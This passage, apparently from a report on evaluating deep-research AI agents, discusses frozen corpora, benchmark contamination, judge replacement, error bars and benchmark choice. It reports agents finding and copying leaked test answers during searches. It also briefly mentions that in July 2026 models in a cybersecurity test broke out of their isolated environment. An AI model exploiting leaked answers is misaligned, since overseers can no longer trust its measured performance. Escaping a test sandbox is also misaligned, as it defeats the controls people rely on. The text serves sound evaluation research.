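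Human checkers make mistakes too, as when PhD students missed many of DeepFact's planted errors. But a benchmark builder could have specialists check a random sample of the statements that passed the citation test. With 200 statements per agent, the builder could estimate the share of these that are true to within about five percentage points, not counting error from the specialists' own mistakes.

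## Keeping a benchmark usable as the web and the models change

A benchmark can work well when it is released and be of little use a year later. The web pages its tasks rely on change or disappear, its answers leak, the best agents come close to the top score, or a company withdraws the model that judges the answers. Each problem has a remedy, and the work it takes depends partly on where the tasks came from.

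### Storing the web

Two teams that run the same benchmark on the live web six months apart are giving their agents different tests. A new article may have made one question easy, and a deleted page may have made another impossible to answer. Even agents tested on the same day may use different search engines. A frozen corpus removes these differences because every agent searches the same stored pages.

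In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a frozen corpus for BrowseComp, whose 1,266 closed questions came with answers but no sources. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. The model failed on 124 questions, and the researchers couldn't download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005, marking the passage that supported each clue. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions.

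A corpus that contained only the right pages would be too easy to search, so the researchers added decoys. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results for each search. The finished corpus has 100,195 pages. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the supporting pages for a question at once, but 14.6% when it had to find them by keyword search.

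With the pages fixed, researchers can change the search tool and keep the agent the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with keyword search and 70.1% with a tool that matches texts by meaning. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) also report a score of 59.9% with Google. On the live web, a reader could easily credit a 14-point difference like this to the agent.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an 89-task benchmark from the company FutureSearch, uses a different kind of archive called RetroSearch. For each task, a program runs background searches, branches into more specific ones and stores the pages it finds. The median number of stored pages is about 10,000 for tasks that check a claim and 111,000 for tasks that gather evidence. During a test, RetroSearch sends the agent's query to Google, removes any result without a stored copy, and has a model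 write new summaries of the rest from the stored text.

The order of the results therefore still comes from Google on the day of the test. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak information and assume that the effect is minimal, but it may grow. As newer pages fill Google's results, RetroSearch will have to remove more of them and may have few results left to show. A builder who wants the same results for years also needs their own search index, like the one for BrowseComp-Plus.

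### How well a stored copy replaces the web

Bosse and colleagues found that agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents on the live web. They collected all the results within two months, so the archive and the web had little time to diverge, which made the comparison a good test of whether the archive is a good copy. Coelho, Ning and colleagues report a similar result for DeepResearchGym, where systems that searched the stored pages performed about as well as those using commercial search.

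The evidence that a small corpus is enough is weaker. Chen, Ma and colleagues added millions of general web pages to theirs and tested two agents again. They describe the result as about ten times larger, but it is nearly 100 times larger:

| Agent | Search method | Accuracy with 100,195 pages | Accuracy with 9.8 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Keywords | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Meaning | 10.4% | 7.1% |
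| Search-R1 | Keywords | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1 | Meaning | 10.4% | 8.3% |

They conclude that the larger corpus doesn't change the findings. Searching by meaning still does better, but its lead for Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Both agents also averaged fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than 20, so the test provides little evidence about strong agents.

*CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million documents from a collection built independently of the benchmark. A question qualifies only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirm that the collection supports every step. Using an independent collection also reduces a possible bias in the original corpus, for which o3 proposed the first candidate pages.

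The biggest drawback of a frozen corpus is that outsiders can't connect commercial agents to it. Bosse and colleagues had to run 11 commercial products by hand on the live web, once per task, and leave out the quarter of the tasks that require blocking a page that contains the answer. FutureSearch's updated leaderboard uses a frozen snapshot and leaves out commercial tools, according to *A guide for LLM-assisted web research*, its post about the benchmark. The leaderboard is therefore useful for comparing models but not for choosing between subscriptions to OpenAI's and Google's agents.

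Frozen corpora also leave out parts of the web. The BrowseComp-Plus corpus contains only text, with no interactive pages, video or unprocessed PDFs. A frozen corpus also can't be used to test whether an agent finds current information, such as this month's price for a refrigerated truck.

### Answers that models remember

Freezing the pages doesn't help if a model already knows the answers. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which a model can get them:

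| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any form | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The text from which somebody wrote the question | Control the sources, or require several of them |
| Temporal | News of how an event turned out | Ask about events after the training data ends |
| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern | Vary names, numbers and wording |
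| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the agent and read its logs |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination, in which the questions themselves leak into training data. Tasks derived from documents are especially exposed to derivative contamination, in which models are trained on the source material. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports, which were probably in the models' training data.

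Angulo and colleagues count a system's earlier exposure to the material as contamination only if it lets the system reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure. An agent writing about the magnetic compass of birds may reasonably use what it remembers, but a test of searching doesn't serve its purpose if the agent doesn't need to search.

Researchers can estimate how much models remember by taking away their search tools. Without search, GPT-5 correctly answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and o3 19.5%, while the other eight models stayed below 8%. Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the two models on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports scores without search of up to 44.5%, for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, when a question counts as correct if any of four attempts is right. It attributes such results to broad knowledge and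 points out that a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation. Removing search can't distinguish broad knowledge from training on the benchmark, but in either case the benchmark score overstates how well the agent searches.

The same paper also tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus after removing every page that supported an answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any tools. The paper concludes that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess. But an agent that finds only decoys may be right to drop an answer it can't support, so a low score can reflect caution as well as dependence on memory.

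*LiveBrowseComp* addresses this with questions about recent and obscure facts. Each of its 335 questions depends on something published in the 90 days before the set was built. One starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and leads to the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, which is good evidence that the new set isn't simply harder.

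The paper also concludes that old rankings no longer reliably predict performance, but that conclusion depends largely on one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last of the 11 on BrowseComp to sixth. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between the two sets is about 0.77 with all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2.

The questions rely on facts that were recent in the first half of 2026, so models trained since then may be able to answer some of them without searching. A set like this needs to be replaced several times a year to keep its advantage.

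### Answers that agents find while searching

An agent can also come across the test itself on the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three cases: search results from sites that often host test material, pages with the question's wording or context, and pages with both the question and its answer. They used a model to check the pages for leaked answers. On one set, it caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

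Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, a widely copied set of exam questions. Alibaba's Tongyi agent found leaked answers to about 24% of the questions. It got more than 95% of those right, compared with 84% of the questions where only a suspicious site had appeared in the search results. If it would have got 84% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, they added about three points to its overall score.

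Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no suspicious site appeared (20.8%). But "suspicious" sites include general ones such as GitHub, and the agent found the full answer to only three questions, which would add two points if it copied all three. The rest of the gap may be because the questions with no suspicious site were harder.

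How often answers leak can depend more on the agent than on the questions. On another set, MedQA, Tongyi's agent found leaked answers to under 3% of the questions, while Google's agent opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of the 100 questions the researchers sampled. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that leakage during a search depends on the individual run, so a benchmark's builder can't rule it out in advance and the people who report a score have to check for it each time.

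Laboratories can do this for their own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, Anthropic describes an improved method for detecting unintended solutions on BrowseComp. It found three more cases in the best single-agent run, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 in a run with several agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran those 11 questions again, eight of the answers were still correct without the leaks, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

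Telling a model to avoid the answers is a poor substitute for blocking access to them. Angulo and colleagues don't count such an instruction as a control, because the test would then depend on whether the model obeys it. ReportBench and DeepResearch Bench II both rely on such instructions. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when models in a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment, although the testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings.

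Agents are most likely to find a task's answer while searching if the task was derived from a document, because the document contains the answer and is usually public from the start. For expert-written tasks and users' queries, the risk begins mainly when the builder publishes the tasks and rubrics. DeepResearchGym is an exception because its answer key comes from public pages that users clicked.

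The measurements so far come mainly from closed questions. A leaked one-line answer isn't enough to write a report from, but a published rubric might nearly be enough if its criteria state the answers, as those of DeepResearch Bench II do. Bosse and colleagues avoid this by publishing only eight sample tasks, but outsiders then can't check the others for errors.

### When scores run out of room

Anthropic's best score leaves about 170 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions unsolved, and newer models have probably reduced that number. Some of the questions may no longer have an answer that anyone can verify. Students checked 1,005 questions for BrowseComp-Plus, and 175 failed the check, most often because the students couldn't find enough evidence even though they knew the answer. The highest score an agent can earn by research may therefore be well below 100%.

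Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8 out of 1 on their benchmark, because some answers are subjective or mistaken and the models that help with scoring make errors. The best agent in their 2025 test scored 0.51, nearly two thirds of that maximum. The estimate is rough, but publishing one helps readers recognise when a benchmark has little room left to measure improvement.

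Tests that require reports can also saturate. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compare ten models on deep research tests in law, tax and journalism for the information company Thomson Reuters. In journalism, the ten models scored between 66.3% and 84.5%. In law, the top four scored between 88.9% and 90.8%, so the law test is no longer much use for choosing among the best models, though it can still identify a weak one.

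The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, but builders then have to decide what should make them hard. *LiveBrowseComp* excludes any question that any of three people solves within 30 minutes, so its difficulty doesn't depend on particular models, as it does when a filter keeps whatever a current model gets wrong. However, this method takes up to an hour and a half of human searching per question, before anyone has checked the answer.

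Gao and colleagues' DR-Arena makes its questions harder whenever both agents do well, so it shouldn't become too easy as agents improve. But its ratings only compare agents with one another, so an agent that improves at the same rate as its rivals keeps the same rating.

### When Google withdraws the judge

The model that judges a benchmark can also be retired. Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge for DeepResearch Bench, on June 17, 2026. In May, Du and colleagues tested three replacements on the 200 reports that people had already graded. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 73.0% of pairs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%. They chose GPT-5.5, but its lead amounts to five or six pairs out of 300, so any of the three would have been reasonable.

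Scores from the old and new judges still can't go in the same ranking. Comparing each report with a reference cancels out a judge's general strictness, but not its preference for one text over the other. If Gemini gave a report and its reference 8 out of 10 each, the report's score would be 50. If GPT-5.5 gave the same report 7 and the same reference 7.5, the score would fall to 48.3. Recent agents near the top have been separated by as little as 0.3 points.

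The correlation between the judge's average scores for the four agents and people's average scores was 99.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 89.7% with GPT-5.5. Four agents are too few to show which judge is better, but the drop suggests that GPT-5.5 changes the gaps between the agents' scores or even the agents' order.

Du and colleagues also changed how the program removes citations and other clutter from very long reports, and replaced the model that checks citations. A difference between an agent's old and new scores could be due to any of these changes. If they had first run the new judge with the old cleaning method, they could have separated the effects.

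The maintainers otherwise handled the change of judge sensibly. Until the end of May they accepted scores from either judge and showed them on separate leaderboards. From June they accepted only scores from GPT-5.5, and they promised to regrade the reports from their original paper. Other teams have to resubmit their reports to stay on the new leaderboard. Regrading an agent's 100 reports would cost about $13 at the old judge's price, so missing reports are a bigger obstacle than the cost.

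A benchmark builder could avoid being forced to change judges by using a model with downloadable weights, which no company can switch off. It would have to pass the same tests as any other judge, and Qwen3-32B, one such model, did badly in REFLECT.

### Replacing old tasks

Eventually a builder needs new tasks, and each origin makes a different part of the work easy:

| Origin | Where new tasks come from | What still takes people's time |
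|---|---|---|
| Existing documents | Newly published texts | Checking the criteria |
| Experts | New commissions or paid client work | Writing tasks and rubrics |
| Real users | The product's query log | Writing and reviewing rubrics |

New documents are the easiest material to obtain because a program can collect them, as it does for DeepScholar-Bench. Their recency also gives some protection against derivative contamination, until the next models train on the same texts. For *LiveBrowseComp*, annotators write questions about recent events taken from public databases of news, films, games, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws.

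Commissioning a new set from experts costs as much as the first one did, unless the experts are already doing the research for another reason. About 40% of the tasks in Deep Research Bench came from FutureSearch's work for clients, who in effect paid for both the questions and the answers. Bosse and colleagues expect that share to grow. Another 25% reproduce research that others had published, and the team invented the rest.

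FutureSearch's third forecasting benchmark has 2,386 questions about events whose outcomes are already known, which agents research in a frozen corpus. This gives results immediately instead of after months. However, a model whose training data includes the outcome can answer without doing the research, so each new generation of models needs questions about later events.

DRACO has the largest supply of possible tasks. Zhong and colleagues designed its process so that a program could keep producing new ones, with people doing a final check for safety and quality. But experts would still have to write the rubrics, and at the pace of the original set, first drafts of the rubrics for a hundred new tasks would take them 75 to 100 hours.

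Replacing all the tasks at once also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones, because a lower average could mean either that the agents got worse or that the tasks got harder. To make the comparison possible, a builder could run several agents on both the old and the new tasks, or have the same people attempt both, as in *LiveBrowseComp*.

A task's age alone is a poor guide to whether to drop it. Chen, Parker and colleagues point out that some very old legal precedents remain binding while later rulings replace others. Somebody therefore has to check every answer in a law benchmark at each refresh, even when the question hasn't changed.

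## Reading the scores and choosing a benchmark

In September 2026 Meituan compared its own agent, LongCat, with three competitors. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives their scores on three public benchmarks:

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench (expert-written) | DeepResearch Bench II (document-derived) | ResearchRubrics (expert-written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan's LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
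| OpenAI's | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Anthropic's | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Google's | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

The agents rank in the same order on both expert-written benchmarks, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's swap places on DeepResearch Bench II. The scores don't support the conclusion that Anthropic's agent is better suited to document-derived tasks, for reasons that apply to many tables like this one.

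### Three scales in one table

LongCat's 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench means its reports earned more marks than the reference reports. Its 51.35 on DeepResearch Bench II means it met about half the criteria taken from experts' articles. Its 79.83 on ResearchRubrics is the percentage of available points it earned after penalties. Because these scores measure different things, it makes no sense to say that LongCat is better at ResearchRubrics than at DeepResearch Bench II.

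The gaps between agents aren't comparable across columns either. First and last place are 5.04 points apart on DeepResearch Bench, where scoring against a reference compresses the differences, and 14.91 points apart on ResearchRubrics.

The LongCat report also averages these scores with those from Meituan's in-house benchmark and calls the result a "descriptive average". The benchmark with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on such an average. OpenAI's agent leads Google's by 12.1 points on this average, and 8.5 of those points come from the in-house benchmark, where the two agents scored 76.59 and 42.49.

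### Could the gaps be due to chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of all the tasks that it could have contained. A different sample would have given different averages, and the standard error estimates how much they would typically vary. When two agents have done the same tasks, the calculation starts with the difference between their scores on each task:

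standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of tasks)

The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Meituan didn't publish a standard error for this comparison, so working one out requires an assumption. Suppose that each agent's scores on DeepResearch Bench have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 because they find many of the same tasks hard. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 5 points:

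√(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.5 × 5 × 5) = 5

With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is 0.5. LongCat leads OpenAI's agent by 0.30, with a 95% interval from -0.68 to 1.28, so either agent could be the better one. Establishing a lead that small would take about 1,070 tasks. OpenAI's lead of 1.52 over Anthropic's agent is more convincing because its interval, from 0.54 to 2.50, excludes zero. Four other agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard scored between 54.78 and 55.99 that month, so those four, LongCat and OpenAI's agent were all within about 1.2 points of one another.

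Matching the scores task by task makes the comparison more precise. Without it, the standard error would be 0.71. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends matching in general, because it requires no extra runs.

The swap on DeepResearch Bench II could also be due to chance. Anthropic's agent leads OpenAI's there by an average of 1.02 points over 132 tasks. That lead would be statistically significant only if the per-task differences between the two agents had a standard deviation below about 6 points. The standard deviation is probably much larger, because scores can vary widely between tasks. LongCat, for example, scored 89.29 on a task about AI in portfolio management and 11.43 on one about generative AI and jobs. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from -1.5 to 3.6 points.

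These intervals are rough, and they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They leave out two other sources of variation: an agent writes a different report each time it runs, and a judge may give the same report different marks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against calculating intervals this way with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and most open-ended benchmarks have fewer than that.

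Scores are also less certain when tasks are related. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for groups of questions about the same passage. *DRBench Pro* has three tasks for each of its 48 starting articles, so its 144 tasks probably provide less information than 144 unrelated ones.

### What else differs between the columns

Even if the swap is real, task origin is only one possible explanation:

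| | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for a good answer | A report by Google's agent, with criteria by a model | Points from an expert's article | Rubrics by experts |
| Judge | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Source of Anthropic's score | Meituan's test | Meituan's test | An outside source |
| Used in Meituan's design studies | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

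The scoring criteria explain the swap in rankings better than the source of the tasks does. On DeepResearch Bench II, Anthropic's agent scored higher than OpenAI's on recalling information, by 44.37 to 41.97, but lower on analysis and presentation. It still comes out ahead overall because recall makes up about three quarters of the criteria. If the three parts counted equally, OpenAI's agent would lead by 60.4 to 58.8. Expert-written tasks might therefore produce the same swap if their rubrics emphasised recall.

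An agent's rank can also depend on which model judges the reports. Wu and colleagues had several models grade reports by these four agents on 20 tasks. Changing the judge from GPT-5.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro moved LongCat from third place to first. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the judge for ResearchRubrics, where LongCat has its largest lead.

The products also change while keeping the same names. Meituan tested Google's agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, and the agent came last on all three benchmarks. In *MiroEval*, from March 2026, Google's agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and beat Anthropic's agent by 69.9 to 67.7.

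Each agent uses its own search tools, which can affect scores more than the choice between leading models. On *DRBench Pro*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 with its built-in web search and 47.94 in a standard workflow that searches a stored copy of Wikipedia. Some of that gain may come from searching Wikipedia in particular, because the benchmark takes its criteria from it.

Finally, Meituan tested its own product, LongCat. It had used subsets of DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics to study design choices for LongCat, which has its clearest leads on those two benchmarks. It also trained its models on tasks and rubrics made from review articles, a method similar to the one used to build DeepResearch Bench II. The published averages leave out missing reports, so they don't always cover the same tasks for every agent.

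### Nine agents on CompareDR

Wu and colleagues ranked a larger group of agents on CompareDR, whose 40 tasks come from the same three benchmarks:

| Agent and model | Total |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, GPT-6 | 83.08 |
| Meituan's LongCat | 82.62 |
| Kimi, K3 | 78.86 |
| Anthropic's, Claude Opus 5 | 66.93 |
| MiniMax, M3 | 64.46 |
| GPT Researcher, GPT-5.5 | 58.96 |
| Baidu's DuMate, model undisclosed | 56.06 |
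| Google's, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.22 |
| Alibaba's, Qwen 3.8 Max | 38.45 |

The 0.46-point gap at the top is again too small to mean much, particularly since another batch of LongCat's reports scored about 14 points lower. The judge also compares reports directly with each other on reasoning, synthesis and readability. An agent's total therefore depends partly on its eight competitors here, and isn't equivalent to the same total earned against a different group.

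CompareDR's ranking is more useful for checking whether document-derived tasks inherently favour Anthropic's agent. More than half of its tasks come from DeepResearch Bench II, yet OpenAI's agent beats Anthropic's by 16 points. OpenAI's agent had a newer model by then, which could account for some of the lead, but the result still makes an inherent advantage for Anthropic's agent less likely.

Wu and colleagues could test the effect of a task's origin more directly by publishing separate scores for the tasks from each benchmark. The agents, judge and type of criteria would then be the same for every origin. Language would still complicate the comparison, since the tasks from DeepResearch Bench II are mostly in Chinese and those from ResearchRubrics are all in English.

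### Studies that change where the tasks come from

*Dr.Credit* (2026) collects scores from earlier papers for three agents, and these also seem to show an effect of origin. Google's agent came first on DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics but last on ResearchQA, where it scored 68.5, against 75.3 for Perplexity's and 79.2 for OpenAI's. ResearchQA takes many of its criteria from survey articles. As in Meituan's table, the two expert-written benchmarks agree and the document-derived one differs. However, the difference could also come from ResearchQA's much shorter rubrics, or from the fact that different teams ran the tests.

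*MiroEval* comes closest to varying only where the tasks come from. Its builder, MiroMind, tested 13 agents on 35 tasks modelled on its test users' requests and 35 that a program generated from web trends. It used the same judges and scoring method for both sets.

Twelve of the 13 agents scored lower on the tasks modelled on users' requests, and the average was 67.2, against 70.0 for the generated tasks. The agents ranked in a similar order on both sets, with a rank correlation of about 0.91, calculated from the published scores. However, OpenAI's agent came first on the generated tasks, beating MiroMind's by 79.3 to 79.0, while MiroMind's came first on the user-based ones, by 76.0 to 74.2. With 35 tasks in each set, that change could be chance. MiroMind's agent may also have an advantage on the user-based tasks, since they follow requests that people made to MiroMind's own system.

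The two sets are more alike than their labels suggest, because language models wrote the tasks in both, and the program that generated the second set also worked from examples of users' queries. So the study can't show how agents would rank on queries in users' original wording or on tasks written by experts.

Research on search engines supports the same conclusion. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), which covers a long-running series of public tests, reports that search systems ranked similarly on real queries and on queries written by language models. The paper warns that generated queries may favour systems built on the model that wrote them.

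*DRBench Pro* offers some evidence of that kind of bias. Claude Opus 4.8 built the original tasks, and Claude Opus 5 came first on them. When the researchers had Kimi K2.6 build ten tasks from the same starting articles, Claude Opus 5 still led, but its advantage over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to measure the bias, but the drop is a good reason to check which model wrote a benchmark's tasks.

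Rewording a task seems to matter less. Patel and colleagues replaced the abstracts in DeepScholar-Bench with two-sentence summaries and then with single research questions. The rankings stayed largely the same, except on two measures of citations.

So far, the source of the tasks seems to affect agents' scores more than their ranking. A stronger test would collect tasks on the same subjects from documents, experts and users, and have the same specialists write every rubric. ResearchRubrics took 28 hours per task. At that rate, 300 tasks would take 8,400 hours, so splitting CompareDR's results is a sensible first step.

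### Similar scores, different failures

An overall score also leaves out how an agent fails. In October 2026, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* examined two open-source agents on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, scored 53.6. Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, scored 48.0. GPT-5 then read the records of each run and labelled the errors:

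| Runs out of 100 | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims its sources didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

Someone who checks every fact but needs a strict format might prefer Step-DeepResearch, despite its lower score. Most people would be better off with Open Deep Research. A model's error labels need checking too, and a run with a labelled error can still produce a correct answer. On one closed benchmark, GPT-5-mini had 19 error-free runs in 100 but answered 41% of the questions correctly.

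### Choosing a benchmark

A reader can choose a benchmark in six steps:

1. Write down the decision, and the smallest difference between agents that would change it.
2. Match the task origin to that decision. Users' queries suit questions about how well a product serves its users. Expert-written tasks suit specialist work in which a good answer covers points that the request doesn't mention. Document-derived tasks suit tests that must be large or easy to renew.
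3. Count the tasks in the relevant subject and language. If there are fewer than about 20, use the benchmark only to draw up a shortlist.
4. Read a few of the rubrics or reference reports, and look for criteria that a good answer could reasonably fail.
5. Check how often the judge agrees with people on reports of similar quality, and whether the judge's maker also sells one of the agents.
6. Grade 20 to 30 reports by hand, with the agents' names removed, before looking at the judge's scores. If the two disagree often, find out why before relying on the benchmark.

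The answers will differ with the decision, as the cases of a developer, a hospital and a researcher illustrate.

### A developer comparing two versions

A developer deciding whether to release a new version should test it on requests from the product's own users, with their consent and in their original wording. The old and new versions should do the same tasks in the same week with the same search tool. A public benchmark is still useful for catching problems with requests that current users don't make.

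If the per-task differences between the versions have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 200 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 1 point. Repeating each task also helps, but less than adding new ones. In an example by Miller with right-or-wrong scores, doubling the number of tasks halves the variance, while running every task twice reduces it by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

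Small improvements can still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of coding agents on 500 tasks, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs of the whole set and a 1-point gain about 36. A developer who can't do that many runs is better off testing larger changes, or several small ones together.

Small gains in score are often indistinguishable from noise, as Meituan's studies of its editing step show. The LongCat report gives 95% intervals for ten comparisons between differently edited versions of the same drafts. The intervals were 1.8 to 4.9 points wide, and only two excluded zero. In one case, the judge credited an edited report with facts about hydroforming, a way of shaping metal, though most of those facts were already in the unedited draft. A developer can measure this kind of noise by grading some unchanged reports twice.

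### A hospital buying a tool

A hospital needs to know how often a tool will give its staff dangerous advice, and no overall score measures that. The public benchmarks have few medical tasks. *DRBench Pro* has six on health, and *MiroEval* has at most eight. DRACO's medical tasks are more relevant because their scoring heavily penalizes harmful recommendations, but there are too few of them to base a purchase on.

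The hospital should therefore collect about 30 questions from its own clinicians and remove patient details. It should keep repeated questions and questions the tool should decline. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared real and generated queries for systems that answer from a fixed set of pages. The real queries were short and concentrated on a few pages, and nearly half needed either live information or an explicit refusal, two cases that generated test sets usually don't cover.

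Accuracy should count separately from the quality of the writing, because a tool that scores higher for quality can also make more factual errors. On the 70 text-only tasks in *MiroEval*, Kimi's reports scored 75.7 for quality and OpenAI's 73.8, but the fact-checking model found 595 wrong claims in Kimi's reports (about 8.5 per report) and 170 in OpenAI's (about 2.4 per report).

Two clinicians should read each report without knowing which tool wrote it, and mark any statement that could harm a patient. For two tools and 30 questions, this would take 60 to 120 hours in total, at 30 to 60 minutes per reading. If they find no dangerous statement in a tool's 30 reports, the true rate of dangerous reports could still be as high as 10%. With 100 reports, the limit would be about 3%. A sample of 30 is therefore enough to reject a tool that is often dangerous, but too small to establish that one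 is safe. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

### A researcher measuring progress over years

A researcher who wants to compare agents from 2026 and 2029 needs tasks, pages and grading that stay the same. *DR³-Eval* (2026) warns that testing on the live web introduces "uncontrollable temporal volatility". Document-derived tasks suit this comparison because a frozen corpus can include the evidence for every answer. BrowseComp-Plus provides such a corpus for closed questions. For reports, *DRBench Pro* has a standard workflow that searches a copy of Wikipedia from July 2026. Commercial agents can't run in either setup, so the results would mainly show progress in the underlying models.

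Changing the judge partway through a series could make the later scores incomparable with the earlier ones. When *MiroEval* replaced its usual judge, a GPT model, with Gemini, overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points and the ranking stayed the same. The best and worst of the 13 agents were only 17.3 points apart, so a graph that mixed the two judges would show a jump almost as large as that gap without any improvement in the agents. The researcher should keep every report so that a new judge can regrade the old ones.

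Later models may also have learned the tasks or their sources during training. Each year the researcher could add a small set of tasks from new documents and run both newer and some older models on it. If the newer models beat the older ones by much more on the original tasks than on the new tasks, memorization is a likely explanation.

Human graders' standards can drift too. To check for this, the researcher can mix 20 old reports in with the new ones each year and ask specialists to grade them all without seeing the dates.
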